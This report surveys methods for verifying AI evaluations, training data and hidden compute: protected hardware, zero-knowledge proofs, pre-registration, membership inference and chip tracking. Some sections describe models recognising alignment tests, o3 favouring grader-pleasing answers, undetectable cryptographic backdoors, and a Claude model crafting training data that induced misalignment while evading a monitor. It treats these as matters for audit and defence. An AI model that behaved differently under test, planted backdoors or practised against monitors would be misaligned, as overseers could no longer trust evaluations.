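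This time the code was also sensitive, because Google's software for running Gemini contains trade secrets and an evaluator's scoring code may reveal its methods. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting each side hide parts of its code. A checking program confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. None of the approved functions can send data out of the machine, so an evaluator can accept code it hasn't read.

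The pilot didn't fully meet that standard. Gemini depends on functions that exist only inside Google, and replacing them was too much work for the project. AVERI therefore agreed to run some code it could neither read nor check against the list. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the machine's operating system from its source code and get the same fingerprint. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

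Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that a protected machine is trustworthy as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude against its users. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model under test. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google cannot see the prompts, but that assurance therefore rests partly on Google's word. An evaluator who suspected Google would want another company's cloud and no unread code in the machine.

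Google and AVERI published no score. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its run, then gave Google a confidential report. The pilot tested confidentiality more than certification, since the public has no result to check. The team estimates that the protections add under 5% to computing, based on earlier Nvidia measurements, and regards legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Larger models will need many protected chips working together, which the team plans to try next.

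### Tying a score to a model and a test

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that produces a certificate other people can check. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test questions and scoring code. The auditor sends both, encrypted, to a TEE, and the developer sends the model. The TEE fingerprints all three, runs the test, and signs a statement that links the fingerprints to the score. The statement goes into a public log. When customers later use the service, another TEE starts only if it has loaded the model with that fingerprint, and it signs each answer.

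The team built a prototype on Amazon's cloud using Llama 3.1 8B, with the weights compressed to 4 bits. It sent the model 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The protected machine had no AI chip and produced fewer than two tokens per second, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An unprotected AI chip cost 12 cents for the same number of tokens, so certification made the test about 48 times as expensive. The factor of 21.7 in the team's summary compares the AI chip with ordinary processors outside the protected environment. Protected AI chips have since removed most of the extra cost.

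A zero-knowledge proof can replace the protected machine. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proved each of a model's test answers separately and bundled the proofs with the fingerprint of the weights, so that anyone could recompute the score. The bundle reveals every answer, and a rival could use the answers to train a copy of the model, so the paper also describes a further proof that reveals only the total score.

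The work is now mainly of historical interest because its models were tiny. For a language model with 250,000 weights, each proof covered one token, took 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte key. At that speed, 500 one-token answers would take 16 days on a single machine. FlashProve proves answers from a model over a million times as large.

Liang and colleagues apply the same idea to larger language models with zkLLMPoT, which they presented in October 2026. Although its name refers to proof of training, it proves nothing about how the developer trained the model. The auditor first announces the kind of score it wants and the range it will accept. The developer then commits to the weights, and the auditor chooses the test texts only after that. This order blocks the forged-data attack of Luck and colleagues.

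But the developer sees the texts afterwards, so the auditor needs new ones for each audit. The score also measures only the probability that the committed model assigns to a given text. For a safety test, the auditor might supply a dangerous request followed by a refusal and check that the model assigns the refusal a high probability. This differs from judging a response that the model writes itself.

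### What the certificate says

A sound certificate from any of these systems supports one statement:

*The model with this fingerprint obtained this score on the test with that fingerprint, using the stated scoring procedure.*

A certified score is only as reliable as the hardware or proof system behind it. Showing that the score applies to the model customers use requires a separate check of that model's identity.

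The certified score is exact for the questions in the test but only an estimate for anything else. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the model gave toxic answers to 12 of 500 prompts (2.4%). Because of sampling error, the rate for similar prompts could be from about 1% to 4%. Even a model that passes all 500 could fail on up to 0.6% of similar prompts, and a popular service answers millions of prompts a day. MLCommons warns that a good result on its test doesn't mean a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weakness.

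Keeping the test secret makes the score harder to interpret. A developer could write 500 trivial questions, commit to them, and truthfully certify a score of 100%. South and colleagues call results on a fully private test "information-free in a vacuum". Such results become useful when the reader can compare two models on the same committed test, or when someone the reader trusts has examined the questions. Schnabl and colleagues have the regulator examine them. The evaluator could also publish the questions after retiring the test, so that anyone could check them against the old fingerprint.

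### The same model, 70% or 100%

A model's score also depends on the software around it, which supplies instructions, tools and memory and sets how many attempts the model gets. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% with the standard setup. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test. A certificate that named only the model and the questions could give either score and still be accurate.

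Less visible choices also affect the score. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Schnabl and colleagues measured some of these scores and cite the others.

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| 4-bit weights, unreadable answers counted as wrong | 51.4% |
| 4-bit weights, unreadable answers left out | 57.4% |
| 16-bit weights and a different context length | 58.9% |
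| Five worked examples in the prompt, published result | 66.7% |

Schnabl and colleagues' design lets a developer certify that a compressed copy came from the full model, test the copy, and deploy the full model with the copy's score. If this had been a test of a dangerous ability with a limit of 55%, then under the stricter way of counting, the copy would have passed and the full model would have failed.

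The developer should therefore commit to the whole setup before the test, including the instructions, tools, numerical precision, sampling settings, number of attempts and scoring code. Attestation can cover all of this, but a zero-knowledge proof needs extra work for each part. South and colleagues point out that certifying a programming score without showing the code the model wrote would also require proving what happened when that code ran.

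Committing to a setup prevents later changes but doesn't ensure that the setup is good. A developer selling a model wants a setup that brings out its best performance, but has reason to prefer a weak one in tests for dangerous abilities. The number of attempts allowed, for example, can greatly change the result. A model that succeeds at a hacking task on 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. For danger tests, the evaluator should choose the setup, or at least be free to improve on the developer's.

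### Models that suspect a test

Current models often recognise that they may be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute found that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). The Information reports that an earlier Mythos model more often mentioned being tested than its predecessors did. If models behave differently when they suspect a test, a company could release a model with tendencies that the evaluation did not reveal.

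A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it, so the 96% figure doesn't show that the Institute's results were wrong. But it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Certification doesn't solve this, because a proof that a model refused a dangerous request will be valid even if the model refused only because it suspected a test.

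Evaluators can try to make tests harder for a model to recognise. MLCommons says that experts, not real users, wrote the prompts for its benchmark and designed them to be clear-cut and easy to assess. Such prompts may also make the test easier for a model to recognise. An evaluator could instead build tests from real customers' conversations inside a protected machine, where nobody would have to read them, but a program would then have to grade the answers.

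Apollo Research proposes testing earlier versions of the model as well. It thinks that signs of scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding them from its developer, may appear partway through training and disappear before the final version, the only one most outsiders test. MINT Research describes an Apollo experiment on saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one scenario, which involved breaking a promise, the model favoured whatever would please the grader over what the developer wanted 40% of the time in an early version and 87% of the time in a late one. An auditor who tested only one of these versions would have missed the change. If a developer had already committed to its saved versions, an auditor could pick some at random and certify their scores in the same way as the final model's.

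### Backdoors that no test can find

A developer could also build a model that passes every test and misbehaves on command. A crude version would act normally unless the prompt contained a secret password of 20 random letters and digits. There are about 7 × 10^35 such passwords, so an auditor who can only query the model won't find the right one, though an auditor with access to the weights might find traces of it.

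Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved something stronger in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their first result shows how a developer can plant a backdoor in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The developer adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature and changes the answer if it is. Anyone with the secret key can slightly alter an input to get the answer they want. Without the key, an auditor who can query both the clean model and the altered one has only a negligible chance of finding any input on which they differ, using any feasible amount of computation. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, and most internet security already depends on them.

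The second result covers auditors who hold the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks in which the developer is supposed to draw features at random and then train only the last layer. A malicious developer can plant a backdoor by drawing the features from a slightly different distribution and otherwise training honestly. No feasible test can then distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A proof that the developer followed the training procedure would expose the backdoor only if it also showed that the random numbers were drawn as specified.

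The second theorem doesn't extend to the transformers behind today's language models, but the first is still a problem for certified scores, because a zero-knowledge certificate hides the weights and the auditor sees only the model's answers. A TEE could also run agreed tests on the model's internal numbers, though those tests may not be enough either. Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, built backdoors into transformers that an auditor can't trigger even with full access to the weights.

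A later paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), describes a way to remove backdoors without finding them, by asking the model about many random, related inputs and combining the answers. This works if the correct answers follow a simple pattern, such as a roughly linear function, so that some answers determine others. Open-ended conversation has no known pattern of this kind.

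*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who tries to recognise a backdoor's trigger when someone uses it. This is feasible for types of model that are easy to learn from examples, provided that the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. It is not feasible for programs in general, under a standard but strong cryptographic assumption. These theorems concern what a skilled and malicious developer could do, and they aren't evidence that such backdoors are common. They do mean that a perfect score doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor.

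### The best of 27 attempts

Even if every certificate is genuine, the published ones may not be typical. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. *Double Blind Evals* cites the case as an example of publishing only the top scorer.

The effect can be large even when the variants are equally good. Suppose each would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The best of 27 will score about 54% on average. The problem is worse with a pass mark, because a model with a 5% chance of passing any one run has a 75% chance of passing at least once in 27.

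Medical researchers limit selective reporting by registering trials before they begin, and AI evaluators could do the same. Before a test, the developer and evaluator would enter the fingerprints of the model, test and setup in a public log, along with the number of runs, the pass mark and a date for the result. Random seeds would come from a public source after registration, so that nobody could choose one that raised the score. A missing result would then be visible, and a developer who registered 27 variants could not present one as the only attempt.

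The protected machine can't enforce this alone, because in Schnabl and colleagues' design each audit runs in a fresh environment with no memory of earlier runs. The count has to be kept in the log. Keeping the test secret helps more, because a developer who holds a copy can rehearse on unprotected machines for as long as it likes and register only when it expects to pass. In the 2026 Gemini pilot, no code could run without both sides' approval, so the evaluator would have known about every attempt.

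Registration also doesn't stop a developer from choosing its evaluator or refusing to be tested. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Brundage has suggested that developers might pay for audits without selecting the auditor. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. AVERI's Carly Tryens notes that rules of this kind require audits to be secure and private but give little guidance on how to achieve this.

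## Evidence about what data a model was trained on

An auditor who knows what data a model was trained on can choose better tests. For example, a dataset full of working computer exploits would be a reason to test the model's hacking ability. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, give this as one reason to check developers' accounts of their data. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) found that developers mostly made general, unverifiable claims about their data.

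Claims about training data take three forms, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What the verifier has to establish |
|---|---|
| "We trained this model on this dataset." | Training on the dataset produces these weights |
| "We did not train it on this novel." | The record covers everything that shaped the weights, and the novel isn't in it |
| "All our data passed this filter" or "we had a licence for all of it." | Every item meets the standard, and these are the items the developer used |

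### Proof-of-learning

Proof-of-learning began partly as a way to settle disputes over who owns a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) aimed to let the owner of a stolen model show that they had done the work of training it.

1. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals. For every step it also records the settings, which data it used and a hash of those data.
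2. It encrypts this log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, a statistical test shows whether they fit the stated distribution. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs its own log.
4. For each pass through the data, the verifier finds the largest jumps between saved weights and reruns the training steps there.
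5. The verifier accepts the log if every rerun ends close enough to the saved weights, allowing for differences in rounding.

The verifier looks at the largest jumps in the weights because honest training usually changes them a little at a time, while a forger who skips part of the work has to make a larger change at some point to reach the final weights.

The developer can keep its data private until the verifier asks for a particular batch, but repeated requests can reveal much of the dataset. If the verifier reruns a tenth of the steps in each of ten passes through the data, it will see about 65% of the dataset.

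Jia and colleagues argued that forging a training log would take at least as much computation as training the model. That would deter a thief who wants to save money, but not a developer who wants to hide a forbidden dataset and might be willing to pay for training twice. Later researchers forged logs anyway, by exploiting the scheme's freedom for a prover to choose its starting weights and data. Some of the forged logs supported false claims about what was in the training set.

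### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal. Under their scheme, proof-of-training-data, a developer should be unable to find a second dataset that fits the finished model, however much computing it can afford. (Shavit's scheme for catching large training runs assumes that someone can check a training transcript, and this work supplies some of the checks.)

1. Before training, the developer hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes to a number of its choice, and hashes the result to get a seed.
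2. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one comma in one document changes both, so the developer can't tailor data to weights it already has.
3. The developer trains the model, saves checkpoints, and gives the verifier the data, code and checkpoints.
4. The verifier recomputes the seed and checks that the run used it.
5. The verifier measures how well each checkpoint predicts the data that supposedly came just before it. A model fits text it has recently seen slightly better than similar text it hasn't, and this advantage usually peaks at the next checkpoint and then fades.
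6. The verifier reruns any segment that looks suspicious.

The team tested this on GPT-2, using a model with 124 million weights trained on 8.8 billion tokens of text. The memorisation check detected a transcript that joined two separate runs. It also detected one that filled a gap with invented checkpoints, needing only 1% of the data to do so. With samples of that size, the new checks would add about 1.3% to the compute of the original run, not counting reruns.

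Undeclared data are harder to find. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% of extra material from the code-sharing site GitHub to one segment, the memorisation check didn't detect it, because a verifier can't test for documents it doesn't know about. But the weights had changed suspiciously much in that segment, and a rerun confirmed the problem. A modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. Choi and colleagues therefore say that the method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where much of the data doesn't exist when training starts.

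"Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data" describes its checks as heuristics, and new attacks could defeat them. The checks also require the verifier to see all the training data and model weights. To keep these confidential, the paper suggests running the checks on a trusted computing cluster like the one Shavit proposed.

### ZkAudit

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to audit a model without revealing its training data. The developer first commits to every item in the dataset, takes the training order from a public source of random numbers, and proves each training step. It publishes these proofs with a commitment to the final weights. An auditor can later send a program that takes the data and weights as input. The developer runs the program and publishes the output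 with a proof that it is correct. The developer can also refuse to run a program, and would surely refuse one that printed the dataset.

In the team's copyright audit, the developer converts each training image into a list of numbers that describe its features, then proves that none of the lists is too similar to that of a rightsholder's image. Auditing 1,020 pictures of flowers this way cost $108, or about ten cents each. At that price, auditing a billion images would cost about $100 million. Provers have become faster since 2024, but nobody has yet proved a full pre-training step of a large language model. The certificates of Liang and colleagues don't cover the training data, so they can't support any of the three claims.

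ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, and the result of its copyright audit depends on the threshold chosen for "too similar". It also doesn't protect against data poisoning. If an attacker had manipulated the training data, the proof would still correctly show that the developer had trained on that data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes similar proofs for fine-tuning language models, tied to the data's provenance and to a policy.

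A trusted execution environment can link data to weights with much less computation. Code inside it hashes the dataset it reads and the weights it produces, and the attestation includes both hashes. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, consider such hardware the most practical way to attest properties of models and datasets. But they point out that the attestation describes the software as it was at startup, so an attacker who exploits a bug in a machine-learning library might replace the weights after the program has hashed them. Their system, EVOLVE, monitors the program as it runs. This monitoring made requests to two small classifiers take 7% and 113% longer on average. They tested EVOLVE on inference, not training, and it still relies on hardware that a determined owner may be able to break.

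### Filters, licences and privacy noise

A developer can prove that every item in a committed dataset passed a filter, because the filter is a program. Verifying that an item was licensed is harder, because that depends on facts outside the file.

C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed record to a photograph or other file, is one source of partial evidence about training data. The record can state who made the file and when, and whether the creator allows AI training on it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) explains that cropping a photograph invalidates the camera's signature. Editing software can sign the new version, but the verifier then has to trust the software. A valid signature also doesn't show that the signer owned the picture.

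Balan and colleagues also found that current methods can't fully verify how developers clean, select and reformat raw data to produce the final training set. A developer might prove that it had licensed 14 collections and that it trained on a certain final dataset, without showing that the dataset came only from those collections.

Other standards concern how the developer trains the model. One is differential privacy, which limits how much any single training item can influence the model. At each training step, the developer caps the size of each item's gradient, sums the gradients, and adds random noise. Apart from a small probability of failure, adding or removing one item can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection.

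A zero-knowledge proof can cover the caps and the sums like any other arithmetic, but the noise raises two problems. A developer who chose the random numbers could choose ones close to zero, and a verifier who knew them might be able to subtract the noise. The two sides can avoid both problems by generating the noise jointly. The developer commits to a secret number, the verifier replies with a random one, and the proof shows that the noise came from the two combined.

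A proof that a model was trained with differential privacy would support a limited promise of privacy to the people in the dataset. The guarantee is for one item, so someone who wrote 100 of the documents has much weaker protection. Differential privacy also makes it harder to tell whether the developer used a particular item. With ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags 1% of the items the developer didn't use can correctly flag at most 2.7% of those it did.

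### Guessing from the model's behaviour

Authors and publishers who suspect that a company used their work can't make the company produce a proof, so they can only examine the model. Membership inference is a family of tests for guessing from a model's behaviour whether an item was in its training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied it in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* as a threat to privacy, such as that of patients in a hospital dataset. Most versions rely on the model's loss, which tends to be lower on text the model was trained on.

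A model can have a low loss on a text for other reasons, such as training on similar text. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flag items that closely resemble training items but were never in the training set. They conclude that the tests can identify a group of similar items that the model has memorised, but can't reliably show which of them the developer used. In court, a company could show the judge how often the test wrongly flagged such items.

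Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more general objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To convince a judge, an accuser has to show that the test rarely gives a positive result for models that weren't trained on the item. Measuring that false-positive rate directly means training the same model again without the item, probably many times. An outsider can't do this because they don't know the rest of the training set, and the retraining would be prohibitively expensive even for someone who knew it.

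Researchers have tried three substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues reject all of them as general proof:

- **Newer articles.** The accuser runs the test on articles published after the developer stopped collecting data. But these mention newer events and may differ in style, so the model may react to them differently whether or not it trained on the older ones.
- **Articles from either side of the cutoff date.** This reduces the difference, but works only for material from those few weeks. The developer may also have copied that particular website a year earlier.
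- **Unpublished drafts.** The accuser checks whether the model prefers the published version to drafts that nobody else has seen. But publication changes what other people write.

In their hypothetical example of the last problem, J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but none of the novels would still assign a much higher probability to "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone" than to the same text about Leo Osborne. The test would then wrongly indicate that the developer had trained the model on the novel.

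The same team offers a way round the objection: plant something random before publication. A newspaper could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of each web page. Later, it measures how likely the model finds every possible number, or a large sample of them, and ranks the real one among the rest. If the model has never met the number, no rank is more likely than any other. With N possible numbers, the chance that the real one lands in the top k is therefore

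false-positive rate ≤ k / N.

If a model wasn't trained on a number chosen at random from a billion candidates, that number has a one-in-a-million chance of ranking in the top 1,000. Calculating this probability doesn't require retraining the model. The formula holds only if the choice was random and didn't influence anything else in the training data. A meaningless string that only web crawlers read should meet the second condition.

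Planting numbers in text to test whether a model was trained on it doesn't work for books already in circulation. A developer may also strip hidden code from web pages before training, which would remove any numbers planted there, and the test needs an API that reveals probabilities. If the model doesn't give a planted number an unusually high probability, the newspaper that planted it learns little, since the model may have been trained on the article without memorizing the number. Still, this is one of the few checks on training data that don't need the developer's cooperation. A regulator could plant numbers on websites that developers have promised not to use.

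Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. The first is a statistical trace left in the model when a publisher uses a secret key to subtly steer the choice of words in its text. This trace appears even if only 5% of the training text is marked this way. The second is a long, distinctive passage that an accuser gets the model to reproduce from a short prompt, as plaintiffs in several copyright cases have done.

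### Why "we didn't use it" is the hardest claim

A developer can easily show that one exact file is missing from a committed dataset, but this does not rule out a copy with one comma changed, which would have a different hash. ZkAudit's similarity check would find near copies, but it might well miss a translation or a detailed summary. A rule-maker would first have to decide whether those count as copies.

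A model's final weights don't prove what data it was trained on, because different data can produce the same weights. For example, a training step that averages gradients of 1 and 5 makes the same update as one that averages 2 and 4. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) builds on proof-of-learning logs to show that whether a model has "unlearned" an item isn't always well defined. This ambiguity also matters in lawsuits. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers whether a model's owner can rebut a membership test, which infers whether an item was in the training data. An owner who produced a plausible training log without the disputed item would seem to have a rebuttal, even if the real run had included it. Choi and colleagues propose deriving the random seed from the dataset before training, which makes such a log much harder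 to construct afterwards.

Even a perfect record of one training run leaves out whatever shaped the model beforehand. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer that trains on privately scraped data before training on the approved data. Jia and colleagues address this gap with a "chain of trust", in which every set of inherited weights needs its own verified log. Few older models have such logs, and errors accumulate along the chain. If an honest log passes verification 99% of the time, an honest chain of ten passes about 90% of the time. ZkAudit also accepts public pre-trained weights as a starting point. Its flower experiment fine-tuned an existing image model, so the $108 audit covered the 1,020 flower images but not the images used to pre-train the model.

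A model can also learn a document's contents from text that another model wrote. If a model trained on the novel writes a thousand study guides to it, and the developer trains a new model on those guides, the new model may describe the plot and characters well even though no page of the novel is in its dataset. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also cites work on "subliminal learning", in which language models transmit behavioural traits to one another through hidden signals in data. A developer could record which model wrote each synthetic document, but the verifier would then need to know what that model was trained on.

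An undeclared training run could produce both the starting weights and the training text for a declared run. A claim that a model was not trained on certain data is therefore only as strong as the verifier's knowledge of the developer's other computing, however carefully the verifier has checked the declared dataset.

### Data that pass a safety screen

A model could be misaligned even if its developer proves that it was trained from random starting weights on a certain dataset, and that every item in the dataset passed a safety filter. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a team at Anthropic had a Claude model produce training data that would make a small research model misaligned while getting past a monitor much like those in Anthropic's production systems. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded given enough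 attempts. The team never deployed the resulting models, and such monitors are only one of Anthropic's defences.

The experiment was deliberately one-sided, so it doesn't show how often ordinary data would cause this. But a developer that must certify its data against a published filter can practise against that filter in the same way. An auditor could make this harder by choosing at least part of the filter after the developer has committed to the dataset.

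Misalignment can also arise unintentionally. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes how fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code led it to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Other researchers have since produced similar effects with harmless or seemingly unrelated data. The measured rate of misalignment depends on the model, the training setup and the dataset, so filtering the data alone can't establish whether the trained model will be safe.

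*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) proposes to predict such failures before training, from the data, the model and the situations in which evaluators will test it. This could help outside auditors, particularly under rules that require developers to publish their data but not their weights. When the researchers used their predictions to edit real training data, the models often showed less misalignment on a multiple-choice test, but it was unclear whether they behaved any better.

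## Estimates of how much AI computing could stay hidden

A proof about the training records a developer has committed to cannot show that the developer has no other records. If a developer declares 40 training runs, a verifier needs evidence from outside the records to rule out a 41st: the chips, the electricity they draw and the people who look after them.

An undeclared run could use chips the verifier knows about or chips it doesn't know about, perhaps in an unlisted room of a known data centre. A developer might also split the forbidden work between the two groups of chips and stay under the limit on each. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

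### Adding up the declared work

Compute accounting covers the known chips by comparing their declared work with what they could have done. If the difference is too small for a forbidden run, those chips can't have carried one out.

At a large site, even a small remainder is a lot of computing. Suppose that 1% of a site with 100,000 H100s goes unaccounted for over a year. An H100 performs at most about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the missing 1,000 chips achieve 40% of that, they perform

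1,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is above the EU's threshold.

Accounting for AI computing to within 1% is hard because nobody can tell from outside how fast a chip is doing useful work. Baker and colleagues estimate that this rate ranges from below 1% to around 90% of the chip's maximum, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. They describe three ways to deal with this problem.

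In the simplest method, the verifier counts the hours the chips were active and assumes the declared work ran as efficiently as possible. The result depends heavily on that assumption. If the verifier assumes a maximum efficiency of 40% and the operator has secretly reached 45%, the operator can finish its declared work in 89% of the time. At the site above, the remaining 11% would allow about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP of undeclared computing a year. If the verifier assumes 45% and an honest operator reaches only 40%, the operator can't account for 11% of its chip time.

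The verifier could instead estimate the chips' total operations from power and other measurements. But chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the example of a training run declared at 10^25 FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could pass off hidden work as repeated calculations, so Baker and colleagues would cap how many are allowed.

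The third option is to check that each chip's power use and data traffic fit a declared workload. An operator might be able to do the work in fewer hours while keeping the same pattern, and the team says researchers still need to test this.

An operator can also hide computing by exploiting uncertainty across several readings. Suppose the reading from one server fits either 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B, and the reading from another fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could report 100 operations of each task while secretly doing 200 of each. The verifier can reject such a report because swapping the tasks between the servers would have produced more of both.

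Baker and colleagues think that accounting with external sensors suits rules under which it isn't a major concern if a small fraction of computing goes undeclared. At a site with 100,000 H100s, even a small undeclared fraction would be a major concern under the EU threshold.

### Chips without a known address

Accounting can't begin until the verifier knows where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses counts by the research group Epoch AI to estimate how many chips are in unknown locations. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it has located house only about 3 million, or 15% of the total. Epoch was looking for large, visible sites, so a more thorough search would find more.

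Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That figure is a guess, but even 1% of it, or 10,000 chips, would be enough for a training run above the EU threshold if each chip matched an H100 and one operator had all 10,000.

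New chips are easier to track. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. A register could therefore record each chip as it leaves the factory and each later sale. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough for new chips as long as nobody can build a secret factory, and they expect that to remain true for some years. But a register started today would have to rely on owners to declare the chips they already have.

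A register also has to stay accurate after the chips are sold. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends combining it with location checks. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres. If many chips stopped replying at once, that alone would be a warning. Current chips lack this function, and it can't be added to most of them later. The tamper-proof guarantee processors that Petrie and colleagues propose could enforce more, but they don't exist yet.

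### What satellites can pick out

A large data centre is hard to hide from above because it has to get rid of its heat. The table, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's account, shows how the visible signs become less noticeable at smaller sites.

| Site, in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building |
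| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres, so its cooling towers would be unusual for a building of that size.

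Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW. Their evidence is one small open project, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller sites, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody had deliberately disguised the sites in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an operator trying to hide could keep a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents undetected. The largest such site could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

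### A small site on the electricity grid

Electricity meters can reveal much smaller sites, if the verifier can get the readings. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers sites of 16 H100s, the largest cluster that owners could leave unregistered under a draft treaty from MIRI. The servers would draw about 16 kW and their cooling another 10 kW. The total, 26 kW, is about as much as 20 average American households use, at 1.2 kW each.

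Such a site would stand out if it had its own electricity meter. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW, and most of those use far less power at night than during the day. An AI site uses nearly the same amount around the clock. In a sample of 796 metered buildings, only six (0.8%) had a similarly flat pattern. The sample consisted mostly of university and public buildings that average at least 50 kW, so it is an imperfect guide to sites half that size. If the same share held for all 943,000 buildings, about 7,500 buildings with no hidden AI site would look suspicious and need a follow-up.

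A site behind a larger customer's meter is much harder to find. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much electricity as the hidden site, since a smaller host's bill would change too noticeably. Under that assumption, about 235,000 places in the United States could hide a 16-chip site. Inspectors can't tell from meter readings which of these places hide a site, so they have to visit some at random.

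Let N be the number of possible hosts, S the number of hidden sites, g the desired chance of finding at least one, and d the chance that a visit to the right host succeeds. The number of inspections needed is

k = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] / d.

With 131 hidden sites and a 95% target, inspectors need to visit about 2.3% of the hosts if every visit to a hidden site detects it. That is about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year over the two years that Parshall allows for the run. The table gives results for three sizes of run, each spread over 16-chip sites. The inspectors are assumed to know the size of the hidden sites.

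| Hidden run | Sites | Inspections a year, no visit misses | Inspections a year, half the visits miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |

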